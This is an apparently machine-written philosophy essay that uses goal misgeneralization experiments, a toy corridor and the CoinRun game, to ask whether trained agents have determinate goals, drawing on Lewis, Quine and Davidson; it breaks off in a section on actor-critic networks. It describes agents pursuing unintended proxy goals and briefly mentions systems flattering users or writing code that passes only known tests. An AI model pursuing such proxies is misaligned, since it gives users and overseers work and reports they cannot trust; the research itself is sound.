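# Goal misgeneralization experiments as test cases for indeterminate goal ascription

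## The question and the terms it needs

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a machine-learning system keeps its skills in a new kind of situation but uses them for something other than what its designers wanted. Researchers have produced the failure deliberately since the early 2020s, mostly in small neural networks that play simple video games. They train an agent in settings where two goals, such as "get the coin" and "reach the end of the level", require the same behavior. Then they test it in settings where the goals require different behavior and record what it does.

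Researchers usually run goal misgeneralization experiments for safety reasons, since a capable system that pursues the wrong goal can do more harm than one that merely breaks. But the experiments also bear on an old question in the philosophy of mind. People explain what others do by ascribing goals to them, and sometimes two ascriptions fit everything a person or an animal has done equally well. Is there always a fact about which one is right? Trained networks are easier to study on this question than people are, because an experimenter can fix a network's whole history in advance and run the same network through a thousand variants of one situation.

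### Policies, rewards and distributions

Most of the experiments use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. An agent acts in an environment, usually a game. At each step it receives an observation, such as the pixels on the screen, and takes an action, such as moving left. Its *policy* is the rule that maps observations to actions. Here the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights.

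The *reward* is a number that the training process gives the agent for what happens, say 10 for touching a coin and 0 for everything else. The agent plays many rounds, or episodes, and the training process adjusts the weights to make actions that led to more reward more probable. Reward shapes the policy, which remains after training stops, but no step writes a goal into the network.

The *training distribution* is the kinds of situations the agent met in training and how often each occurred. It can be wide in one respect and narrow in another. For example, a game generator might produce endless new levels with different pits and enemies but always put the coin at the far right. A new level from that generator is within the training distribution even if the agent has never seen it. A level with the coin in the middle is *off-distribution* because training included no levels of that kind.

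### A corridor with three goals in it

In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of five squares, numbered from left to right. It starts every episode on square 3, and the coin always lies on square 5. The rewards follow the scheme that *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) used for mazes: +1 for the step that reaches the object, which ends the episode, and −0.1 for every other step. Going straight to the coin takes two steps and earns −0.1 + 1 = 0.9. Going one square left first takes four steps and earns 0.7. The best policy is therefore to go right at once, and any decent training method will find it.

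What goal does the trained agent have? Its designers intended "reach the coin", but in training "reach square 5" and "move right", meaning step right whenever there is room, call for the same two steps. (Rewarding the agent for each rightward step would be a different goal. If leftward steps carried no penalty, it would favor shuttling back and forth and putting off the coin.) Two goals *tie* on a set of situations when they call for the same behavior in all of them, so these three tie on all of training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version, in which a training environment is ambiguous between two goals if, under every distribution used in training, exactly the same policies are optimal for both.

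The tie between the coin and square 5 extends beyond behavior to the training itself. Designers who rewarded the agent for reaching square 5, and had no interest in coins, would have given the same rewards at the same moments. With the same starting network and the same random choices, they would have produced the same agent, weight for weight. "Reach the coin" is therefore the intended goal only because of a fact about the designers, since nothing in the training run distinguishes it from "reach square 5".

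To break the tie, an experimenter has to change the corridor.

| Corridor | "Reach the coin" | "Reach square 5" | "Move right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five squares, coin on 5 (training) | right to 5 | right to 5 | right to 5 |
| Five squares, coin on 1 | left to 1 | right to 5 | right to 5 |
| Seven squares, coin on 1 | left to 1 | right to 5, then stay | right to 7 |

Moving the coin to square 1 separates the coin from the other two goals, and lengthening the corridor separates those two from each other. But lengthening the corridor doesn't help if the coin stays on square 5, because the episode ends there before the agent can walk any further. The table could also have more columns for other goals. For example, "reach the right-hand wall" ties with "move right" in all three rows, and would do so in any corridor with a solid wall at the end. An experiment therefore cannot show that the list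 of goals is complete, even if it separates every goal on the list.

A *distinguishing level* is one in which the best behavior for the intended goal differs from the best behavior for a rival goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) introduces the term and defines it slightly more precisely. Under its definition, a level fails to distinguish the goals when every policy that is optimal for the rival goal is also optimal for the intended one, because training on that level gives no signal against the rival. Varying the levels is not enough to provide that signal. If the coin lay on square 4 in half of the training corridors, an agent heading for square 5 would still pick it up by the quickest route.

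A near tie can also cause trouble. If one training corridor in a hundred has its coin on square 1 and episodes stop after 20 steps, an agent that always steps right earns 0.9 in the ordinary corridors and −2 in the exceptional one, where it pushes against the wall until time runs out. It averages about 0.87, against 0.9 for an agent that always goes to the coin. Training that only has to get close to the best score might produce either agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for scores scaled from 0 to 1. If levels that distinguish the two goals are no more frequent than the margin by which training may fall short of the best score, then some policy within that margin pursues the rival goal in every level. The result shows that such a policy exists, but which policy training finds depends on the *inductive bias* of the network and its training method, meaning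 their tendency to learn some of the solutions that fit the data and not others.

### Two definitions of the failure

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the definition that most later work starts from. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if, in a changed environment, it earns little reward because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward". They call the reward used in training the intended objective, and the one the agent appears to optimize its behavioral objective. A corridor agent that marches to square 5 while the coin lies on square 1 fits the description. One that dithers between squares 3 and 4 earns just as little but shows no competence at anything, and Langosco and colleagues class that as a failure of capability. (They also turn "appears to optimize" into a comparison of probabilities.)

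*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralization so as to also cover systems trained without rewards. A model is *capable* of a task in a setting if it needs little tuning to do the task well there, compared with learning it from scratch. Its behavior is *consistent with a goal* in a setting if an observer can view that behavior, without any tuning of the model, as performing the goal's task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model is capable of what the intended goal requires, but its behavior is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

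The requirement of capability can affect whether a case counts as goal misgeneralization. Suppose training has left the corridor network so specialized in rightward steps that teaching it to walk left would take as long as training a new network. With the coin on square 1, it still walks directly to square 5. This may well count as goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' wording, but under Shah and colleagues' definition it is a failure of capability, because the agent could not have fetched the coin whatever its goal.

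The phrase "consistent with a goal" matters most for the philosophical question. Shah and colleagues took the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which predicts a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The definition is deliberately undemanding. A model can meet it without representing the goal internally or desiring it, and its behavior may be consistent with several goals at once. In training, the corridor agent's behavior is consistent with all three goals on the list. If it goes right when the coin is on square 1, two of them remain consistent with its behavior. Applying the definition to the training period therefore doesn't determine which of the three goals the agent had. Shah and colleagues accept this, writing that there is "no unique revealed objective" because goals in their sense are relative to a setting.

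That is a reasonable choice for engineers, who need to recognize failures. It leaves open whether the agent had one of the listed goals in any stronger sense during training.

### Not knowing which, and there being no "which"

Someone who has watched only the ten thousand training episodes in the corridor cannot tell whether the agent's goal is the coin or square 5. This could be *underdetermination*, where the evidence at hand does not settle which ascription is right, though there may be a fact that does. More evidence, from moving the coin or examining the network, might then settle the question. Or it could be *indeterminacy*, where no fact makes one ascription right and its rival wrong, so no further evidence could settle the question.

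A toy program that Shah and colleagues describe is a clear case of underdetermination without indeterminacy. An assistant learns to book flights for a user, Alice, by searching for weights on cost, stops and night flights that reproduce her past choices. In both of the examples it learns from, Alice chose a nonstop night flight over flights with a stop. Weights of −1, −5 and −3 reproduce those choices and match her real preferences. She dislikes paying more, strongly dislikes stops and dislikes flying at night. But weights of 1, −5 and 2 also reproduce her choices, and an assistant with those weights will later book expensive night flights as if she enjoyed them. An observer cannot tell from her past choices which set the assistant has learned, but it has learned one of them, and anyone who opens the program can read the three numbers. The same question is harder to answer for a neural network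 because it has no such labeled slots.

Noam Chomsky and W. V. O. Quine debated the same distinction in 1968, as Ali Hossein Khani recounts in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*. Quine had argued that rival translations of a foreign language can fit all of its speakers' behavior and that no fact makes one of them correct. Chomsky objected that evidence underdetermines every scientific theory, yet nobody concludes that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that Chomsky had missed the point, because rival translations would remain compatible with the facts even if every physical fact were settled. He held that translation is therefore indeterminate in a way that goes beyond the ordinary underdetermination of theories by evidence.

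For the agent's goal to be indeterminate in Quine's sense, "reach the coin" and "reach square 5" would have to fit equally well once everything is fixed: the weights, the training history, and the agent's *dispositions*, meaning what it would do in any situation, including those it never meets. A tie in training is a much weaker condition. The network already exists on the last day of training, and it would output some move if shown a picture of a corridor with the coin on square 1. So it does not follow from the tie that there was no fact about the agent's goal during training. To reach that conclusion, one has to argue either that unexercised dispositions do not bear on what the agent's goal was, or that some tie survives even when they are counted.

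### Three verdicts

One possible verdict is that the agent had one of the listed goals all along, and a distinguishing level only reveals which. Much of the formal work fits this view. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a map from every possible change in its environment to a policy, so the definition already fixes how the agent would behave in a corridor nobody has built yet. They then prove that if training may produce any agent that performs optimally in an ambiguous environment, it may produce one that pursues the rival goal elsewhere, provided the two goals diverge sharply enough there. On this view, it is open which agent training will produce, but each agent it could produce is definite. However, a definite fact about where the agent would walk does not by itself establish which goal it had, so the verdict needs a further argument connecting the two.

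Another verdict is that there was no fact about which goal the agent had. Dennett accepts this possibility for any system, since two interpretations can be tied for best and there need be no deeper fact that decides between them. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) make a similar point about AI in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They ask whether the goal of a mouse in a maze with cheese is this piece of cheese or any cheese, cheese now or cheese later, or just an end to its hunger. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Swapping the cheese might answer some of these questions, but others are harder to settle by experiment. In the corridor, moving the coin cannot distinguish "end the episode as soon as possible" from "reach the coin" as long as touching the coin is the quickest way to end an episode.

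The philosopher David Chalmers gives a more general reason to expect this kind of indeterminacy. His *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out a classic principle that a system desires something roughly when it acts in a way that would bring it about if its beliefs were true. He notes that theories that fix the content of mental states by such facts about use "often leave many indeterminacies". He adds that many philosophers now also appeal to facts about what information a state carries, which might remove some of the indeterminacies.

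The remaining verdict is that the agent had neither goal as described. For example, seeing the coin might add a push toward the coin in the agent's network, while standing on square 3 adds a push to the right. The two pushes point the same way in training. When the coin is on square 1, they oppose each other, and the agent moves in the direction of the stronger one. This differs from indeterminacy because there is a fact about what drives the agent, though neither "reach the coin" nor "reach square 5" describes it correctly.

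Brown and Young found something close to this in trained networks. They trained 108 agents to reach a colored shape in a maze, such as a red cross, some on one target and the rest on two in succession. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, many with shapes or a color that no agent had met in training. Training had not dictated how to choose between these objects, but the choices were orderly enough that one score per object predicted which member of a held-out pair an agent would reach more often about 90 percent of the time. The scores varied by degree with the objects' features, and shape usually counted for more than color. Some of the value an agent had acquired for its first target persisted after training on the second. A defender of the one-goal verdict can reply that a set of graded values is itself a goal, described more finely. That may be so, but nobody would have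 put that goal on the original list.

The same three-way choice arises for far larger systems. Researchers disagree about whether powerful AI systems will come to pursue reward for its own sake, some almost arbitrary long-term aim, or a patchwork of habits. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* traces all these predictions to the same justification, that a system with any of these motivations would do well in training. A follow-up essay, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, uses the word "kludges" for the patchwork case. Such a system pursues a collection of proxy goals that happened to be rewarded in training, such as flattering the user or writing code that handles only the known test cases.

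## Radical interpretation and how a tie between goals could survive it

Whether the corridor agent had a definite goal during training depends on what it takes to have a goal. In *Radical Interpretation*, the philosopher David Lewis (1974) imagined an investigator who knows everything about a man called Karl as a physical system but nothing yet about his mind. Lewis asked what would settle, given those physical facts, what Karl believes and desires.

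Lewis labels the physical facts P. They include how Karl moves, what light and sound reach him, what every particle in him is doing and everything that has happened to him so far. They also include counterfactual facts, such as how he would move if different light reached his eyes. Lewis was not asking how anyone could find out about Karl. The all-knowing investigator is a way of asking how far the physical facts fix the mental ones. He assumes that nothing else could fix them, so that "where determination by P leaves off, there indeterminacy begins". Two physically identical Karls could not want different things. (If two interpretations of Karl are equally correct, both are equally correct for his double, so the two men still do not differ.)

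We can't realistically learn all of P for a person, but we can learn a good part of it for the corridor agent. A five-square corridor has only twenty ways to place the agent and the coin on different squares, and a laptop can compute the network's move in each, including those that never came up in training.

### Reasons for acting, and reasonable attitudes

Lewis gets from P to beliefs and desires by using what he calls the general theory of persons, the commonplaces people use to make sense of one another. He draws six principles from it. Four concern language, so only two apply to an agent that doesn't speak.

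The Rationalization Principle requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for his behavior. Lewis spells this out with decision theory. Karl's beliefs supply probabilities for what would follow from each thing he could do at a given moment, and his desires supply utilities, which are numbers for how much he wants each outcome. What Karl does should have the highest expected utility, or tie for it. "Behavior" here means bare movement, such as an arm going up, because describing the movement as signing a check would already assume something about Karl's intentions.

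In the training corridor, this principle does not distinguish wanting the coin from wanting square 5. If the agent knows where things are, going straight to the right has the highest expected utility whichever of the two it wants. The principle also allows some absurd interpretations, such as that the agent wants to reach square 1 and believes that stepping right will take it there.

The Principle of Charity is meant to exclude such absurdities. It requires us to interpret Karl as believing and desiring what he ought to by our standards, since we have no others to apply. A crude version would give Karl our beliefs and desires. Lewis prefers a version that withholds attitudes Karl's history has given him "no reason to share" and ascribes the mistakes we would have made after the same evidence and training.

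He also suggests a more exact form. Some common method of forming beliefs should lead approximately from our evidence to our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to his. Some common set of basic values should also yield approximately our desires given our beliefs, and Karl's desires given his. The match can only be approximate because training also changes people's methods and basic values. For example, Karl may have learned to beware of hasty generalizations, or to like raw eel.

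### Fit, humanity and naturalness

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) divided the constraints differently. *Principles of fit* tie the content of a state to its causes and effects. For example, a state is an intention to raise one's hand only if it typically makes the hand go up. *Principles of humanity* limit the contents themselves by calling for attitudes that would be reasonable in someone who had lived the subject's life, much as the refined version of charity does.

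He proved that fit alone cannot determine what a subject believes and desires. In a simplified model, an interpretation consists of two functions over possible worlds. C gives each world a probability and so captures how the subject's beliefs respond to evidence, while V gives each world a desirability score. C and V fit the subject if, after any possible course of evidence, the subject would do something that C and V together rank at least as high as any alternative. Two worlds are equivalent if the subject's evidence and behavior are the same in both. Whether C and V fit depends only on the total probability of each group of equivalent worlds and the average desirability within the group, not on which world in the group gets which numbers.

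In one world, the agent in the corridor touches the coin and nothing else happens. In an equivalent world, it touches the coin and a power station fails, unseen, a thousand miles away. A sensible interpretation might give the uneventful world 90 percent of the group's probability and a desirability of 1, and the blackout world 10 percent and a desirability of 0, for an average desirability of 0.9. If we swap the two pairs of numbers, the average is still 0.9, but the interpretation now has the agent nearly certain that a blackout will accompany the coin, and wanting the blackout. No move the agent makes in any corridor could be evidence against this swapped interpretation, so some ties survive even when every disposition counts as evidence. The principle of humanity has to exclude the swapped interpretation, on the ground that nothing in the agent's history would lead anyone to expect blackouts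 or want them.

Lewis thought that the principle of humanity in turn needs a distinction among properties. He held that any class of things, however miscellaneous, corresponds to a property, so any two things share infinitely many properties. *Natural* properties are the few that make the things sharing them really resemble one another and that bear on what things can cause. Naturalness comes in degrees. For example, Dorr and Hawthorne say in *Naturalness* that Lewis would count being negatively charged as much more natural than being either negatively charged or part of a spoon. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* attributes to him one measure of naturalness, on which a property is more natural the shorter its shortest definition in perfectly natural terms. The more natural a content is, the more *eligible* it is, which means it is a better candidate for what the subject believes or wants.

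Lewis applies this to a puzzle of Saul Kripke's. "Quaddition" is an operation that agrees with addition for small numbers but gives 5 whenever one of the numbers exceeds a certain bound. The puzzle is what makes it true that a person doing sums intends to add and not to quadd, if she might give up when the numbers got too big. Lewis answers that quadding is "worse by a disjunction", so she intends to add by default, and she could intend to quadd only by doing or thinking something that positively favors that interpretation.

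The same reasoning shortens the list of possible goals for the corridor agent. "Reach the coin until the end of 2030, and square 1 after that" fits everything the agent did in training, as do countless similar goals, and no experimenter could test them all. Because they are less natural than "reach the coin", we can rank them below it without testing them. Naturalness is much less useful for ranking "reach the coin" above "reach square 5", because "reach square 5" isn't a patchwork.

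The agent does not need a concept of naturalness for this to work. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, explains that the constraint is part of the theorist's account of what determines content, so the subject does not have to accept it. He also finds its metaphysical commitment hard to deny, since it only requires that some ways of grouping things are more natural than others, independently of our theories. However, Dorr and Hawthorne report that some philosophers consider talk of naturalness a serious mistake in metaphysics. Anyone who rejects naturalness has more ties to break, because they need another principle to exclude the patchwork goals.

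Elliott argues in *Radical Misinterpretation* that Lewis puts fit first and uses humanity mainly to break ties between interpretations that fit equally well. Humanity includes naturalness, but it also limits what a subject can want for its own sake (a basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible) and what it can find plausible before it has any evidence.

Elliott's main aim is to correct a common reading on which Karl has whatever attitudes would make him as rational as possible, given what he has actually seen and done. He blames much of the confusion on the 1974 paper, which Lewis himself later called too behavioristic. Three of Elliott's corrections affect how the theory applies to a trained agent:

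- Folk psychology credits people with only a modest degree of rationality, so the best interpretation isn't the one that maximizes it. A corridor agent that occasionally dithers can still want the coin.
- Beliefs and desires are real inner states with typical causes and effects. They are not a shorthand for patterns of behavior, so what goes on inside a network is relevant.
- What the subject would do after other evidence counts. A man may be afraid of clowns although no circus ever comes to town, because part of having that fear is being disposed to run from red noses and silly shoes.

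Elliott also denies that the interpreter must establish what Karl perceives before establishing what he wants. Whether a state is a perception of something round depends partly on what usually causes it and partly on how it affects Karl's beliefs and behavior. Likewise, we cannot assume at the outset that the network sees the coin as a coin. A state inside the network that responds to the coin but never affects how the network moves is a poor candidate for a perception of the coin.

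### Why Quine and Davidson expected ties

In Quine's best-known argument, a translator works among people whose language nobody else knows. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The translator writes down "rabbit", but "undetached part of a rabbit" would fit equally well, since the two are always present together. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, it doesn't help to point at an ear and then at a foot and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, because the words the translator takes to mean "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as". Quine held that the only relevant facts are speakers' dispositions to verbal behavior. Rawling quotes him as saying that translation is indeterminate relative to the totality of those dispositions, and adds that Davidson took the same view of interpretation, including the ascription of beliefs.

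In training, the coin is always at the end of the corridor, just as a rabbit is always present with its parts. But an experimenter can move the coin, whereas nobody can show a speaker a rabbit without showing its parts. Quine's example therefore supports a tie between "reach the coin" and "reach an undetached part of the coin", which no arrangement of the corridor could break. It doesn't support a tie between "reach the coin" and "reach square 5" once we consider what the agent is disposed to do when the coin is elsewhere.

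Donald Davidson, Quine's student, gave another reason to expect several good interpretations. An interpreter can offset a change in one kind of attitude with a change in another. Suppose a woman uses "blue" for emeralds and most other things that people call green. One interpreter can take her to mean green and credit her with a true belief about emeralds, while another can take her to mean blue and credit her with a false one. Davidson thought that either interpretation could work if the interpreter stuck to it, and that nothing in the world shows which is right. An interpreter can make a similar trade between beliefs and desires for an agent that walks past a coin.

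Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperatures. He did not conclude that there are no facts about meaning. Both scales rank objects from coldest to hottest in the same order. The goals "reach the coin" and "reach square 5" are not just two notations for one state in this way, because if the coin lay on square 1, an agent with the first goal would go there and an agent with the second would go to square 5. If two goals agreed about everything the agent would do and everything happening inside it, the difference between them might be no more troubling than the difference between 0 and 32 degrees for the freezing point of water. How common such cases are is disputed. Jackman argues that radical interpretation leads to much less indeterminacy than people usually suppose.

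### The argument for indeterminacy

Lewis's framework makes it possible to state exactly what would have to hold for a tie between goals to leave no fact about which one an agent has. For the coin and square 5, the argument runs:

1. The two goals fit the agent's behavior equally well.
2. Charity, given the agent's history, favors neither goal.
3. The two goals are equally natural.
4. Nothing else determines which goal an agent has.
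5. Therefore there is no fact about which of the two goals the agent has.

(Lewis treated naturalness as part of humanity, but it is a separate premise here because different evidence bears on it.) The agent can still have desires if the conclusion is true. Lewis (1983), in *Philosophical Papers*, says that if several interpretations tie for best and conflict, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate to the extent of the conflict. We could then ascribe to Karl only what the tied interpretations agree on. For the corridor agent, we would say only that it prefers getting to the coin on square 5 over stopping short. Lewis's other option, which he calls more daring, is to ascribe everything that any of the tied interpretations contains, so that the agent wants the coin and also wants square 5.

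Premise 1 is ambiguous about how much of the agent's behavior counts as evidence. It is true of what the agent did in training. If it also covers what the agent would have done in corridors it never met, one test with the coin on square 1 might refute it. The most direct reply for defenders of a definite goal is that Lewis includes such facts in P and in his principles of fit. Even then, a goal explains a movement only when combined with a belief about where things are, so an agent that ignores a coin could want it and be mistaken about its location.

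It also matters whose behavior counts. Lewis came to think that his 1974 paper had considered Karl too much in isolation, and that an interpretation should work for Karl's whole kind. His example is a defective pocket calculator, which can be in the state of storing a certain number in register 17 even if that state no longer has its usual effects, because it has those effects in other calculators of the same model. The corridor agent's kind is harder to identify, because networks that start from different random weights may have no internal states that correspond one to one. Lewis says that if human brains turn out to differ that much, Karl's kind may contain only Karl and his counterparts, meaning Karl as he might have been in other circumstances. On that approach, one network's behavior with the coin moved is direct evidence about its own goal and only indirect evidence about another's.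 Lewis counts the choice of kind as a further source of indeterminacy when it is unclear and affects the result.

### Does training give the agent a reason to want the coin?

The evidence for premise 2 is the record of which levels the agent met in training, how often it met them, and what it was doing when rewards came. Designers who cared only about square 5 would have produced the same record, so an interpreter applying charity can't favor the coin on the ground that the coin earned the reward.

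Charity might favor the coin for some other reason. The crude version does, because people like coins and few of them care about a particular square of a corridor. But the refined version does not ascribe this kind of desire, because nothing about money ever reached the network. A better argument is that a person put through the same episodes would probably take the coin to be the goal, since it is the conspicuous object and the episode stops when the agent touches it. If charity means ascribing what we would have wanted in the agent's place, that is some reason to ascribe the coin as the goal. It is a weak reason, because such a person, unlike the network, would come to the corridor after a lifetime of picking things up.

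Charity has clearer consequences for the agent's beliefs. Anyone who had found ten thousand coins at the right-hand end would expect the next one there. If the agent goes right when it cannot see the coin, charity therefore supports ascribing a reasonable mistake about the coin's location, and the agent may still want the coin. The mistake is harder to excuse when the coin is in plain view on square 1.

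The record can also break the tie. In the earlier variant, one training corridor in a hundred has its coin on square 1, so an agent that always steps right misses the coin about a hundred times over ten thousand episodes. Its training therefore gives it a reason to want the coin rather than square 5. If the agent still walks right every time, charity favors the coin and fit favors square 5. On Elliott's reading, fit has priority, and charity can decide only between goals that fit the agent's behavior equally well. Square 5, or "move right", therefore remains the better ascription.

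Reward may not even be a reason, since the corridor network never receives it as an input. The training process uses reward to change the weights, which is more like giving Karl a new taste than giving him evidence. Lewis says that if we knew by common sense exactly how training affects basic values, we could build those effects into a better principle of charity. He excludes scientific findings because using them would change the subject from belief and desire as ordinary people understand them. People know a little by common sense about how upbringing shapes a person's tastes, but nothing about what a million small weight adjustments do to a network. Someone less strict than Lewis could train many networks in the same corridor and use the results to refine the principle of charity. Premise 2 would then be partly an empirical claim about inductive bias.

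As it stands, the principle of charity constrains how we interpret a network much less than how we interpret Karl. Elliott takes the principle's "common basic values" to be those common to humans, and thinks Lewis would have allowed Martians different ones. So premise 2 is easier to defend for trained agents than for people.

### Naturalness, and whatever else might fix a goal

Testing premise 3 requires comparing how long a definition each goal needs and how much each goal's instances resemble one another. How often networks learn each goal is not direct evidence of how natural it is. Lewis explicitly rejects the view that some properties are more natural because thinkers' states happen to involve them. A network might regularly learn a goal that is unnatural by any objective standard, because of some quirk in how it processes images. Whether the rival goals in the actual experiments were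 equally natural depends on details of the levels and images used.

Premise 4 depends partly on philosophical argument and partly on what experimenters find inside the network. Internal structure is a better candidate for a further factor than the designers' purpose. That purpose is the only thing that separates the coin from square 5 in the training corridor, but if it settled the matter, every agent would have the goal its designers intended, whatever it did later, and goal misgeneralization in the literal sense could not occur. Two networks might make the same moves in all twenty arrangements of the corridor although only one has an internal state that tracks the coin and guides its moves. On Elliott's reading of Lewis, that already counts as a difference in fit, because fit concerns the causal roles of inner states as well as outward movement. Premise 1 should then be about the whole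 network, and observing its moves is not enough to establish the premise.

Lewis would probably have rejected premise 4 and kept his confidence that attitudes are determinate. He ends the 1974 paper with what he calls a credo. If anyone proved that all the known constraints allow two perfect solutions that differ in Karl's beliefs or desires, this would only show that we haven't yet found all the constraints. His only argument for the credo is the lack of convincing counterexamples. The credo is also about Karl, who is human. Lewis thinks it very well confirmed that nearly all humans have beliefs and desires that more or less conform to the theory of persons, but there is no comparable evidence for small networks that play games.

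Lewis also accepted a milder indeterminacy, which he thought hard to deny. Sometimes no interpretation satisfies all the constraints perfectly, and several balance them differently, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. The agent with one push toward the coin and another toward the right may be a similar case. "It wants the coin" gets some of its moves wrong, "it wants square 5" gets others wrong, and neither may be better overall. The credo does not exclude such a tie, because it applies only to perfect solutions.

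## CoinRun: the coin, the end wall or movement to the right

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level, runs and jumps past obstacles, and collects a single coin at the right end. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to measure how well trained agents handle levels they have never seen. Because the coin always lies at the far right, CoinRun later became the best-known example of goal misgeneralization.

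The character dies if it hits an obstacle, such as a saw or a moving monster. A level ends when the character dies, when it touches the coin or after 1,000 steps, and only the coin brings any reward. The agent sees the area around the character as a 64×64-pixel color image.

A program generates the levels and varies their length, height and frequency of obstacles, which keeps the agent from simply memorizing routes. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton and colleagues, 2020) compared agents trained on different numbers of levels. One trained on 100 levels completed 99.96 percent of those but only about 62 percent of new ones. One trained on 100,000 levels completed 99.57 percent of those and 99.25 percent of new ones. An agent with that much training can generally get through new levels, so lack of skill is not a good explanation if it regularly misses a coin it could easily reach.

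Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed the one thing that the level generator keeps fixed. They trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 ordinary levels, with the coin always at the right end beside the wall that closes the level. Then they tested it on levels where the coin lay at a random but reachable spot. The agent sometimes ran into the coin, but it often missed it and carried on to the end of the level. (Their paper is an early version of *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Langosco and colleagues, which added some of the experiments below.)

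Two goals that were equivalent to reaching the coin in the five-square corridor are not equivalent to it in CoinRun. CoinRun levels differ in length, so an agent that ran a fixed distance and stopped would miss most coins. An agent that wanted to end each level as soon as possible would jump onto the first saw, because dying also ends a level, and would earn almost no reward. But reaching the coin, reaching the end wall and moving right all lead the agent to the same place in every training level.

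### Coins collected by accident

An agent indifferent to coins will still collect many of them. Displaced coins often lie on the way to the right-hand end, and running into one counts as a success whether or not the agent was aiming for it. We therefore need to estimate how many coins an indifferent agent would collect and use that as a baseline.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, compared a trained agent with a baseline of this kind. They trained the agent as Koch and colleagues had, on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, and tested it on 50,000 levels with displaced coins. The agent reached the coin in 59.13 percent of these levels. The baseline, an untrained program that switches at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down, reached it in 55.50 percent.

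The gap of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be chance. If the program also played 50,000 levels, the standard error of the difference is about 0.3 points. But the gap may have little to do with coins. The program misses the coin in 44.5 percent of levels. If the trained agent hit coins by accident as often as the program did, and the whole gap came from aiming for them, the agent would be fetching the coin on purpose in about 8 percent of those levels (3.63 divided by 44.5).

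Even 8 percent may be too high, because the trained agent is also better at avoiding monsters and lava, so it gets further and passes more coins. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that this explains the entire gap. Skill could also have the opposite effect, since an agent that jumps well may clear a coin that a clumsy program would bump into. Comparing two players with different skills can't separate these effects.

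Shah and colleagues ran a better control, which kept the player the same and changed only whether the coin was visible. They trained CoinRun agents with a different learning algorithm, then tested them on levels with displaced coins. Average rewards over ten training runs with different random starts were nearly identical whether the coin was visible or invisible, so seeing the coin made almost no difference to how often the agents reached it.

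Unlike Koch and colleagues' agent, these agents also had a form of memory. An agent that chooses each move from a single picture, as Koch and colleagues' did, might leave a coin behind because the coin had gone off the screen. That can't be the whole explanation if agents with memory leave coins behind as well. Armstrong and colleagues also show an episode in which their agent keeps jumping against the end wall while the coin is in view behind the agent. This is stronger evidence against the goal "reach the coin" than the percentages, because an agent that wanted the coin and recognized it would only have to turn around.

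Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent that does pursue displaced coins. They used their algorithm, ACE, to compare the agent's training observations with pictures from 50 of the new levels. ACE produced two hypotheses about what the reward had been for, one matching the right-hand end and one matching the coin. A person can choose between them by looking at two pictures. After 100,000 more training steps with the coin hypothesis as its reward, the agent reached the coin in 71.70 percent of levels. It also went back for the coin in the situation where the original agent had stayed at the wall.

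An agent that pursues the coin beats the baseline by 16.20 points, compared with 3.63 for the original agent. The extra training was only a two-thousandth of the original amount. The original agent therefore seems capable, in Shah and colleagues' sense, of collecting displaced coins, and its failure to do so is goal misgeneralization, not just missing skill.

### A wall that doesn't stop the agent

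Koch and colleagues wrote in one passage that the agent had learned to reach the far right end of the level, and in another that it had learned to "move right". These two descriptions of its goal predict the same behavior as long as the level ends in a solid wall.

Langosco and colleagues later tested whether the agent pursued the end wall or movement to the right by making the wall permeable, so the agent could pass through. An agent whose goal was to be at the wall should stop there, or come back if it overshot. Their agent reached the wall 114 times and went through and continued to the right every time, so the true rate of stopping is probably below 3 percent. They concluded that the policy pursues movement to the right and not the wall.

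This conclusion is a little too strong. In training, the level ended as soon as the agent touched the coin beside the wall, so the agent never had to learn what to do next. Passing through the wall rules out the goal of staying there, but not the goal of touching the wall, because the first contact achieves that goal whatever the agent does afterwards.

One reply is that this agent has no memory, so once it is past the wall, it has no record of having touched it. If its goal were still to touch a wall, it should turn back to the one it can see. But the agent never saw the end wall from the far side in training, and may not respond to it there as it does from the left. A better test would put the end wall on a side branch, with open ground continuing to the right, and check whether the agent takes the branch to reach the wall or keeps moving right.

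### Actor and critic

The permeable wall also revealed a mismatch inside the network. Langosco and colleagues trained the network with an *actor-critic* method, in which it has two outputs. The actor, or policy, gives a probability for each possible action. The critic gives a single number, the value estimate, as its prediction of how much reward is still to come. The two outputs share the layers that process the picture and have separate layers after that.

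The value estimate discounts a future reward by a factor of 0.999 for each step of delay. If the agent is certain to reach a coin that gives a reward of 10, the coin's value is 10 × 0.999^100, or about 9.05, from 100 steps away and about 9.90 from ten steps away. An accurate critic's estimates should therefore rise as the agent approaches the end of an ordinary level, whatever the agent's goal is.

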